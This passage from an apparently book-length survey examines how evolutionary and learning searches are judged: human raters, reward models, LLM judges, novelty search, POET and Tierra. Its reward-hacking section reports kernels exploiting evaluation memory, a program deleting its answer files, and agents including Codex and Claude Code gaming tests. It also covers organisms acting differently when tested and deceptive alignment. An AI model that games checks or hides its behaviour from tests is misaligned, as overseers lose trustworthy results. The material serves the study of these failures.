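But a small change to a genome can make a large difference to what the candidate does. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, a single mutation completed the code that a program needed to compute EQU. A prediction based on resemblance would have given the new program almost the same score as its parent, and the search might have lost the most important mutation of the run.

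Takagi also found that good predictions don't necessarily help the user. In one project, displaying the candidates in order of predicted score worked well in simulation, but a test with people showed no significant reduction in fatigue. People judge candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a good mark in an early generation doesn't mean the same as a good mark in a later one, and old marks can mislead a program that learns from them.

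### Learning a model of the judge

A more ambitious approach is to train a program to imitate the judge, then let it evaluate candidates on its own. In 1991 Sims suggested saving people's choices and looking for a system that could generalise from them. Takagi's survey includes a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in two phases. At first, a person shone a light on its sensors whenever it did something wrong, and the program built a model of the person's preferences from these signals. Evolution then continued with the model alone. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, used a predictor of the user's scores in designing a microscopic resonating device.

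The method that AI developers now use goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed the better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r such that:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

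If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 50%. If A scores two points more, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The agent then learns to behave in ways that the model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no ready-made reward function, with about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They used reinforcement learning, in which a single agent improves by trial and error, but an evolutionary search could use the same kind of model as its fitness function.

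If 900 comparisons were enough for our run of 100,000 evaluations, the human work would fall from 50 working years to just under one. With hour-long tests, each comparison would take two hours, for a total of 1,800 hours. But intelligence is surely harder to judge than a backflip, so 900 is probably far too few.

People would also have to keep adding comparisons as the candidates changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the results were worse. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The model had been trained on the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so its scores for more skilled play were unreliable. A search for intelligence would face this problem throughout the run, because it is meant to produce candidates unlike any that people have judged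 before. Collecting 900 new comparisons every 100 generations would take nine working years.

### Language models as judges

A language model has already learned much about human preferences from text, so a programmer can use it as a judge without first collecting comparisons. *OMNI*, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to decide which tasks are worth learning. Earlier methods chose tasks on which an agent was making progress, but an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations of the same task. In OMNI, the language model therefore takes a list of the tasks the agent can already do and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way did better than agents given random tasks or tasks chosen only for progress.

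This could help with planning the stages of incremental evolution. But the researchers had deliberately added many repetitive and practically impossible tasks to one of the lists, so the language model had to avoid tasks that any person would also have rejected. That is much easier than predicting which simple skill will eventually lead to scientific reasoning.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, by Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), gives the judge a more direct role. Language models write variations on stories, poems and opinion pieces and score their quality. The scoring model also rates each text on another scale, such as how happy the ending is, and the program keeps the best text found at each point on that scale. The search found good texts over more of the range than methods that did not select for variety. People who read the results agreed reasonably well with the model's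 ratings. This agreement is useful evidence because the model had already selected the texts they rated, but the texts were short and any reader could judge them.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But an average like this is a poor guide to what happens when a search selects for the judge's approval. Suppose a judge is right about 999 candidates in 1,000 but gives the highest score to the last one, which is worthless. The judge is 99.9% accurate, but if the worthless candidate and each of its descendants leave two copies per generation, they fill a population of 1,000 in ten generations.

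*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the collapse of a training run in which one language model judged another's answers. The model being trained began to produce only a short opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, and the judge accepted this as a correct answer. Several leading models of the time made the same mistake when used as judges.

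*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which process both images and text. As on the original website, the search had no overall goal, and the results depended on which images each agent chose to develop further. This removes human fatigue, but the paper acknowledges that the work still depends on a pretrained model. Several copies of one model may also make more similar choices than several hundred people would, which matters if Picbreeder owed its best images to the variety of its users.

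Using a language model as the judge also adds computation. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to process 1,000 words or pieces of words. The small network and simulated world in our earlier example used 1.2 × 10^7 operations per test, so the judge would use about 17 million times as much computation as the test.

### Does every step need a person?

The table compares what people still have to do under each of these methods. The last row adds a fixed rule, such as the rewards in Avida.

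| Judge | What people do | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for every candidate | Judge throughout the run | Tiredness and changing standards |
| A person, for a sample | Judge less often | Guessed scores for unseen candidates |
| A model of the person | Compare candidates early, then add comparisons | Unfamiliar candidates |
| A language model | Write the instructions and check the results | Mistakes that the search can exploit |
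| A fixed rule | Write the rule before the run | A rule that rewards the wrong thing |

Evolving intelligence therefore does not need human judgement at every step. Avida populations evolved EQU without anyone judging the programs, and 900 human comparisons were enough to guide a much longer training run. But someone chose the rewards in Avida, and people had to keep correcting the reward model as behaviour changed. A language model can replace the person during the run, but its judgement comes from the people who wrote its training text and those who rated its answers during training. These methods mostly move human judgement earlier, when it takes less work but people have not yet seen the candidates it will apply to.

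Moving the judgement from a person to a fixed model or rule also changes the kind of error. A tired person may prefer a candidate today and reject it tomorrow. Takagi cites simulations in which such inconsistency, based on measurements of real people, had little effect on the search. A fixed model or rule makes the same mistake every time, so each generation can exploit it a little further. Occasional checks by a person can catch this, as long as the person can still tell good candidates from bad ones.

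Judging the candidates becomes harder as they improve. Once two candidates both give answers too advanced for the judge to follow, the judge may rate them equally or prefer the one that sounds more convincing. In a few fields, it helps that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a program can verify a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found. Most of what we call intelligence can't be checked this way, including the ability to give good advice about a decision whose results will take years to appear.

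## When selection meets the criterion and misses the intention

Candidates exploit a criterion when they score highly without having the quality the programmer wanted. The language model that won its judge's approval with a stock opening phrase did this, and so did Axelrod's strategies when they took advantage of weaknesses in eight particular opponents. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it.

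Suppose a programmer evolves robots to escape from a maze. If robots score only by reaching the exit, the criterion can't distinguish between them at first because none of them get there, which is the bootstrap problem again. If they score by their straight-line distance from the exit, but the only route out initially leads away from it, the criterion is deceptive because a robot on the right route first loses points. Robots can also exploit the criterion. For example, if the simulator misses collisions at high speed, they may evolve to go fast enough to pass through the walls.

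A missing signal or a deceptive criterion usually keeps the best score low, so the programmer can see that something is wrong. But when candidates exploit a flaw in the criterion, the score rises just as it would in a successful run.

### Why a bigger search finds more flaws

If each candidate has a small chance q of triggering a flaw in the test, the chance that at least one of N independent candidates does so is:

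P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The test measures quality perfectly, except that one candidate in 100,000 triggers a flaw and scores 200.

| Candidates tried | Typical best score without the flaw | Chance that some candidate triggers the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 149 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 166 | 63% |
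| 10,000,000 | 178 | almost 100% |

With 1,000 candidates, the winner almost certainly has a true quality of about 149. With ten million, about 100 candidates trigger the flaw and one of them wins, so testing 10,000 times as many candidates probably produces a worse winner, with a true quality close to 100.

An evolutionary search builds on earlier improvements instead of drawing each candidate independently, so candidates that don't exploit the flaw can do much better than in the table. But the search also copies candidates that do exploit it, and later mutations can make the exploit more effective.

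A search can also find flaws that people have missed for years. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe one in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to play the Atari game Q*bert, with the game's score as the criterion. The search found a bug that the game's original developers had not known about. After a certain sequence of moves, the platforms blinked and the score kept rising, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

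The search may need far fewer tries when a language model writes the candidates, because the model can read the test and reason about it. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Falling towers, empty lists and playing dead

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They think a gap between the intended and the actual criterion is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. Because they collected only surprises, the anecdotes show how runs go wrong but can't be used to estimate what share of them do.

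In 1994 Sims evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated creatures that were supposed to walk. The criterion was average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs, and fell over. When a ten-metre tower topples, its centre moves about five metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller tower scores higher. Sims fixed this by giving each body time to collapse before the program began measuring its speed.

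Another researcher, Peter Krcah, tried to evolve jumping and had to correct his criterion too. He first scored creatures by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores were now almost ten times as high, but when he watched these creatures, he saw heavy heads on long poles. Instead of jumping, they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung their feet high into the air.

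GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, giving candidate programs more offspring the more tests they pass. In one project, researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the criterion compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them every candidate received a perfect score.

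Charles Ofria, who also worked on the Avida experiment with EQU, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication so that he could study another effect. After every mutation, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed level at first, then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that he had given every mutant the same inputs in the test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received these inputs, so the system never deleted them. He switched to random inputs like those in the main population, but this only partly worked. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication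 in the main population and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. He had noticed the exploit only because he also measured replication outside the test.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system for speeding up CUDA kernels, the programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models wrote new kernels, sometimes by combining earlier ones, and the system tested them on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. To pass, a kernel had to match the output of PyTorch, a standard software library, within a small tolerance. The system then selected the fastest of the kernels that passed.

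*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. It claimed speed-ups of up to 381 and 147 times for two operations.

Sakana AI had already looked for cheating. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on the technology site Hackster, says that the company threw out some early results because the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. The company had also checked its best kernels on a range of inputs. But after publication, a Twitter user who tested the kernels found a problem the company had missed.

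Sakana said in its correction, quoted in the Hackster article (2025), that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, made the evaluation more robust and promised a revised paper.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes another system for writing kernels, shows how such a fault can arise. KernelBench ran PyTorch's version first and the candidate immediately afterwards, so the candidate could receive the memory PyTorch had just used, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass, because the memory already held the rest.

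For the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they left out the flawed tasks.

Some of these flaws made speed-ups look like much better engineering than they were. In one task, the output was the same whatever data the kernel received, and a kernel that just returned this constant ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. In another, PyTorch multiplied by a matrix that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal, and a kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times as fast. Both kernels gave correct answers on the tested inputs, so a stricter check of the output would not have helped.

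Two later systems that breed programs with language models, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, have also exploited their scoring.

### Repairs and what they cost

The table shows the main repairs applied to the earlier run of 100,000 tests (100 candidates in each of 1,000 generations). The numbers of extra tests are illustrative.

| Repair | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Nine held-out tests of every candidate | 900,000 tests |
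| Nine held-out tests of each generation's best candidate | 9,000 tests |
| Independent re-evaluation of each generation's best candidate | 1,000 tests |
| Twenty evolving tests, each applied to every candidate | 1.9 million tests |
| One-hour human audit of each generation's best candidate | 1,000 hours of work |

If a candidate scores well on the tests used for selection but badly on held-out tests, which play no part in selection, it has probably exploited the selection tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this comparison to study thousands of attempts by AI agents to improve code. In their revised paper, Lange and colleagues tested kernels on input sizes not used in the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues that the original benchmark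 should have required such a test, because some kernels passed at the tested sizes and silently failed at others.

How much computation extra tests take depends on what each evaluation involves. Lange and colleagues needed at least a minute to compile each kernel, so running the compiled kernel on a few more inputs would add little time. But if the test is whether a candidate can learn a new skill, ten tests take about ten times as much computation as one. Running the held-out tests only on the winners takes much less. The programmer must not use the results to choose parents, though, because the tests would then be part of the criterion.

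Held-out tests also fail to expose a flaw if they share it with the selection tests. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always presented food and poison in turn, and networks with almost no connections did well by alternating between eating and refusing. Testing them on new objects in the same order would not have exposed this strategy, so the researchers had to randomise the order.

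Independent re-evaluation means scoring a candidate again with separately written code, preferably on a machine where it can't reach the answers or the clock. A program that deleted the answer files in the main test would gain nothing here. Some protections take almost no extra work. In *Kevin*, the candidate runs first so that it can't reuse PyTorch's answer. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different family of AI chips, includes checks that the submitted kernel actually did the work. *KernelBench v0.1* gives guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

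A second program can catch coding errors in the first, but not a mistaken idea that both share. If both had measured average speed from the moment of release, both would have given Sims's falling towers high scores.

The program can also evolve the tests, by keeping them in a second population and rewarding those that expose weak candidates. A kernel that works at only one input size would soon be tested at other sizes. This can take much more computation than a fixed test because each candidate has to run on many tests in every generation. The tests may also become so hard that every candidate fails, which leaves selection no basis for preferring one candidate over another. New inputs would not have stopped GenProg from returning an empty list, because the fault was in how the test scored the output. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a related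 approach that attacks a benchmark and then repairs it.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that reported an 18-fold speed-up although its calculations were no faster. It had created extra streams of work on the processor, which distorted the timing. According to the paper, detecting such exploits often takes careful human inspection. Inspecting only the final winner takes the programmer an hour instead of 1,000 hours, but by then the whole population may descend from a candidate that exploited a flaw in the criterion. The programmer would then have to correct the criterion and repeat the run.

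An audit of an evolved mind would probably take much longer than an hour. It would also be another test, and Ofria's organisms show that candidates can evolve to behave differently when someone tests them.

### A flawless criterion and the aim behind the behaviour

Even if the programmer removed every flaw from the criterion, the evolved mind might not have the aim that the criterion expresses. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) treat this as a separate problem. They call the match between the criterion and the programmer's intention "outer alignment", and the match between the criterion and the resulting system's goal "inner alignment". Many systems have no goal of their own. A plant, for example, grows by fixed responses that natural selection has favoured, and doesn't compare plans.

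Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It scores one for reaching a door and zero otherwise, and the score is never wrong. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would behave identically in these mazes, so selection can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

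The programmer could choose the colours at random. If the door is equally likely to be red or blue in each maze, the chance that it is red in all ten mazes is less than one in a thousand, so the two aims would almost certainly lead to different scores. But this works only for features the programmer thinks to vary. It also might not expose a system that has a different aim but behaves well during training because it understands that this will help it achieve that aim later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, which is unrelated to a deceptive criterion.

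Human beings are another example. Natural selection favours, roughly, whatever leads organisms and their relatives to leave more copies of their genes. People can plan to achieve goals, but they rarely care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. The number of copies our ancestors left was what counted, so they weren't exploiting a badly written test. They evolved desires, such as those for sex and for the company of their children, that usually led to reproduction. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without reproducing.

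This shows that selection can produce a mind whose aims differ from the criterion, but not how often it would. Humans are a single case, and our aims are related to reproduction, since many people want children and care deeply about them. Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, so they could hardly have aimed to spread their genes. An artificial mind might well understand what its programmer wanted, though it could do so without sharing that aim. Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

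Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a related use of the analogy, the prediction that AI capabilities will rise suddenly during training, as human capabilities did after our brains had evolved. Pope argues that natural selection works very differently from neural network training. What animals learn during their lives is lost when their generation dies, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Gradient descent changes the network's own weights and keeps the changes.

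Genes influence what a person will want, but much of this develops through learning during the person's life, which natural selection can't directly correct. A developer can correct a network's behaviour many thousands of times during training, and each correction changes the weights that produced the behaviour. On this view, training a network is more like bringing up a child than like the evolution of a species, and human evolution provides little evidence about whether the network will acquire the intended aim.

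*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's essay misleading about evolutionary history. That dispute is mainly about why human abilities grew so quickly, and it doesn't remove the difference between the two processes. Pope's objection weakens the inference from humans to networks trained by gradient descent, but it doesn't rebut the maze example, because gradient descent also has nothing to correct while the two aims lead to the same behaviour.

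Pope's objection is weaker against a mind produced by a genetic algorithm, depending on what the genome encodes. If it encodes the finished weights, selection acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour, as gradient descent does. If it encodes a system that has to learn, like Turing's child machine, the program normally discards what each candidate has learned when it replaces that candidate. Selection would then shape the adult machine's aims only indirectly, as it did in humans. Unlike natural selection, the programmer could still change how the candidates are taught or refuse to breed from one whose behaviour revealed the wrong aim.

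## Selecting for novelty or survival instead of a stated goal

In all the methods described so far, someone decides what the finished candidate should be able to do, and selection favours candidates that seem closer to doing it. Some researchers leave the goal out of selection and instead reward candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, or let programs compete to copy themselves and see which survive. One reason for leaving the goal out is that the first steps towards a difficult goal often look like failure.

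### A maze that rewards the wrong route

Suppose a robot starts ten metres west of an exit. A dead-end corridor on the direct route ends in a wall two metres short of the exit, and a robot that reaches the wall has to go back five metres west to get around it. The program scores each robot by how close it is to the exit when the test ends.

Distance from the exit is a deceptive fitness criterion here. A robot that drives straight at the wall finishes two metres from the exit, while one that has evolved to follow the first part of the real route finishes 15 metres away and scores worse than a robot that never moves. Selection removes the robot that follows the route, and the population fills up with robots that drive into the wall. The population could escape only if one mutation turned one of these into a robot that follows almost the whole route.

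Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare a deceptive criterion to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out, so you have to push them further in first. They suggest as a rule of thumb that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely the criterion is to be deceptive, because it becomes harder to say in advance which intermediate steps deserve a reward.

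### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, keeps the usual cycle of testing, selection and mutation but replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is:

1. The program tests a candidate and describes its behaviour in numbers. For a maze robot, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and finds the k most similar.
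3. It calculates the average distance to these neighbours, which is the candidate's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the candidate's behaviour goes into the archive.
5. The candidates with the highest novelty become parents.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over its k nearest neighbours μ_1 to μ_k

If k = 3, a robot that stops at the wall, where many others have stopped, might have neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, which gives it a novelty of 0.2. The robot that went west might have neighbours 4, 5 and 6 metres away, which gives it a novelty of 5. The robot that went west therefore has a much better chance of reproducing, and some of its offspring may get further along the route. The program still checks whether a robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to stop.

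Selecting for novelty differs from trying everything, because many genomes produce the same behaviour and the number of simple behaviours is limited. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in only a few distinct ways. Once the archive of past behaviours contains them, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with NEAT, a neuroevolution method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They ran it with the same settings under different selection rules, using mazes with dead ends that led close to the exit. In the harder maze, a robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores.

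| Test | Selection for novelty | Selection for the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking, average distance in 15 seconds | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |
| Walking, best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | not tested |

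In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that selecting for a goal can fail badly, but not how often it does. In the walking test, more than 40% of the goal-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. This result is less dramatic but perhaps more informative, because nobody designed the walking test to mislead the search.

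### When there are too many ways to be different

A search for novelty can go on producing useless variations indefinitely, as Lehman and Stanley found when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then wander off in any direction and always end up somewhere new. Novelty search solved this maze in only five of 100 runs, and selection for the goal solved it in only two.

Describing behaviour in more detail did not cause the same trouble. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and the search did about as well as before. They think this is partly because NEAT begins with small networks, which can't produce very irregular movements. The search seems to have trouble when there are endless easy ways to be different, as there were in the open maze.

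The success of novelty search also depends on how behaviour is measured. In another test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so a robot at the wall and one in a distant corridor counted as the same if both were two metres from the exit. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39, with the maze and the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

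Novelty search would need a much better description of behaviour to evolve a mind than to evolve a maze robot. If a candidate prints 20 characters, each a letter or a space, it has about 4 × 10^28 possible outputs, almost all of them gibberish. The search could keep rewarding new gibberish for as long as the computer ran. The programmer could instead record which kinds of question a candidate answers correctly, but would then have to choose the questions, which is most of the work of writing a test of intelligence.

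Novelty search also does not reward improvements to a solution once it has found one, since a slightly faster walk is hardly new. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its results with an ordinary fitness function and warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines novelty with competition. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes one such method, MAP-Elites. The programmer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and a measure of quality, such as its walking speed. If height and weight are each divided into ten ranges, there are 100 combinations, and the program keeps the fastest robot it has found for each. The search for stories with happier or sadder endings worked in a similar way.

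The program mutates one of the stored robots, measures the offspring and compares it only with the stored robot of the same height and weight. A tall, heavy robot may have a short, light offspring that replaces the best short, light robot found so far. Clune compares this to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar and would not have been invented by rewarding engineers for stoves that heated food a little faster.

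Clune and his colleagues used the method to prepare a robot in advance, so that it could adapt to serious damage in one or two minutes. But the programmer still has to supply a quality score and the features. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 100 with two features to a million with six, so the programmer has to guess which few features matter. And since the task never changes, a search among walking robots can produce only better or more unusual ways to walk.

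### Evolving the tasks as well

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the program invent the tasks too. POET keeps a list of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged robot in a flat, two-dimensional world. It starts with level ground and a random network, and then does three things repeatedly:

- It makes new courses by altering old ones whose robots already score at least 200, for example by raising a stump or widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if the score there is between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to unusual courses.
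- It improves each robot on its own course with evolution strategies.
- It tries robots from other courses and replaces the current one if a newcomer does better.

A robot solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. To see whether POET's invented tasks had helped, Wang and colleagues trained new robots directly on courses that POET had solved, also with evolution strategies. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The score was deceptive in the same way as the distance to a maze exit. Robots lost 100 points for falling, so these had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still.

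The researchers then tried a planned series of courses that became gradually harder, like the stages of incremental evolution. This approach often solved the easiest group of POET's courses but failed on the two harder groups. When the researchers stopped POET from moving robots between courses, it solved none of the courses in its hardest group.

One robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET moved the copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The original robot reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. A person designing the robot's training would probably not have thought to use stumps to improve its walk on flat ground.

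These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the researchers tested the other methods only on courses that POET had already solved. They also gave the planned series only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target, although POET had also used a great deal on other courses. The results show that POET solved courses the simpler methods didn't, but using it to solve one particular task takes a lot of computation.

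Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, equivalent to about seven years on a single core. With 20 courses, 512 variants per step and 25,200 steps, a run involved up to 258 million tests, not counting the trials of robots on other courses. The networks had only about 2,700 connections.

POET can also only generate courses that its code can describe. That code had parameters for stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, so it could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which extends the system, acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation.

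### AI-generating algorithms

Clune, who worked on POET, proposed a similar approach to the whole of AI. He thinks most researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. He proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm, a program that would find as much as possible by itself. It would rest on three pillars:

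- a search for the architecture of the network, which means how its neurons are arranged and connected
- a search for the learning algorithm, so that the network becomes better at learning new tasks instead of just better at one task
- the automatic creation of tasks and worlds for the network to learn in.

A slow outer search that takes a lot of computation would thus produce a system that learns quickly, as natural selection produced animals that learn. Clune doesn't want people to call this an evolutionary approach, since gradient-based methods could also do the outer search.

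Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied. He thinks selecting directly for intelligence wouldn't work even if we could define it. Breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests, an example he borrows, would run into the bootstrap problem. He would prefer a process that keeps generating varied challenges, and he expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to some of them.

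Clune argues, partly from the history of machine learning, that this could be the fastest path. Researchers spent decades designing programs to detect edges and textures in images, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them. He expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. He also argues that natural evolution proves such a process can work, that it could easily use ever more computing power, and that small teams could start on it at once, whereas the manual path might require a huge project to combine hundreds of parts. He thinks his path is more likely to get there first, but he is highly uncertain.

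The example from computer vision supports the first two pillars better than the third. Those networks learned their own features, but people chose the task and labelled the pictures. An environment generator has to choose the tasks, and Clune admits that he doesn't know what it should be rewarded for. His most promising idea is to favour a world if agents trained in other worlds learn it faster than untrained agents do, but still have something to learn there. That would exclude worlds that are random or too easy, but it might not exclude an endless series of slightly different obstacle courses. OMNI later used a language model to address this problem by choosing tasks that people would find interesting.

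Natural evolution needed what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation, and he grants that his third pillar may need orders of magnitude more than was available in 2019. He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts that save orders of magnitude, but he gives no calculation. Natural evolution therefore shows that this approach can produce intelligence, but not that anyone will have enough computation to use it. Language models have since become far more general than anything POET produced, using architectures, training methods and data that people chose.

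Clune himself raises a different worry, that a mind produced this way is less likely to share our values. A researcher who copied the violent competition of life on Earth might get a mind inclined to violence and deceit.

### Tierra, where programs only have to copy themselves

POET still scores its walkers. In a world with implicit fitness, candidates have no score and leave more descendants just by surviving and copying themselves. The ecologist Thomas Ray built such a world, called Tierra, in software. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argues that selection by a fixed rule can never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms must be free to find ways of exploiting each other that no programmer would think of.

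Tierra's organisms are self-copying programs like those in Avida, and they live in a shared memory that usually has room for 60,000 instructions. Processor time represents energy, and memory represents living space. Ray wrote the first organism by hand, using 80 instructions, and it could only copy itself. As the memory filled, the system removed organisms to make room.

Ray had to design the programming language carefully, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work. Even a language with few basic instructions can have a huge number of possible ones, because each instruction also carries numbers. Ray points to one with ten basic instructions and about 10^11 possible ones once these numbers are included. Tierra's language had 32 instructions, and none of them carried numbers. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern,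 and the system searched nearby for the matching one. This design made mutations less likely to be fatal and also let one organism run another's code.

Parasites soon evolved. A typical one had 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying itself, so it used a neighbour's. Some hosts then evolved immunity, some parasites evolved ways around it, and hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray had specified none of these, which is good evidence for his claim that organisms can find their own ways to succeed.

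The adaptations that evolved in Tierra were all ways to make more copies. The smallest organism that evolved to copy itself without help had 22 instructions, little more than a quarter of its ancestor's length. With equal processor time and about the same time needed to copy each instruction, it would leave between three and four times as many copies as its ancestor. Selection in Tierra therefore often favoured losing code, much as Avida populations tended to evolve smaller genomes when only EQU earned a reward.

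### Polyworld and the growth of neural complexity

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, introduced in 1994, is closer to a world in which intelligence might be useful. Its inhabitants move around a simulated landscape and must survive long enough to reproduce. Each has simple vision, a few possible actions and a neural network specified by its genes. Lehman and Stanley note that flocking and foraging evolved there, though no one had programmed them.

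Yaeger and his colleagues later measured the complexity of these networks as they ran. Their measure is high when different parts of a network do different things but still influence one another. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010) reports that this complexity increased over evolutionary time, and that it grew during periods when the agents' behaviour was adapting to their environment.

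An increase in complexity could be due to drift rather than selection. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) tested this by comparing normal runs with runs that effectively turned natural selection off while holding the population's statistics constant. It found that evolution can select for greater complexity in some conditions, but that in others it selects for complexity to stay the same.

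This is only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to evolve a mind. A network can be complex by this measure without being able to plan or learn a language, and Polyworld produced only the behaviour of very simple animals.

### Why these worlds stop producing anything new

Lehman and Stanley report that innovation eventually slowed in Polyworld, and that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new. A later world called Geb passed a formal test for open-ended evolution but was still far less diverse than life on Earth.

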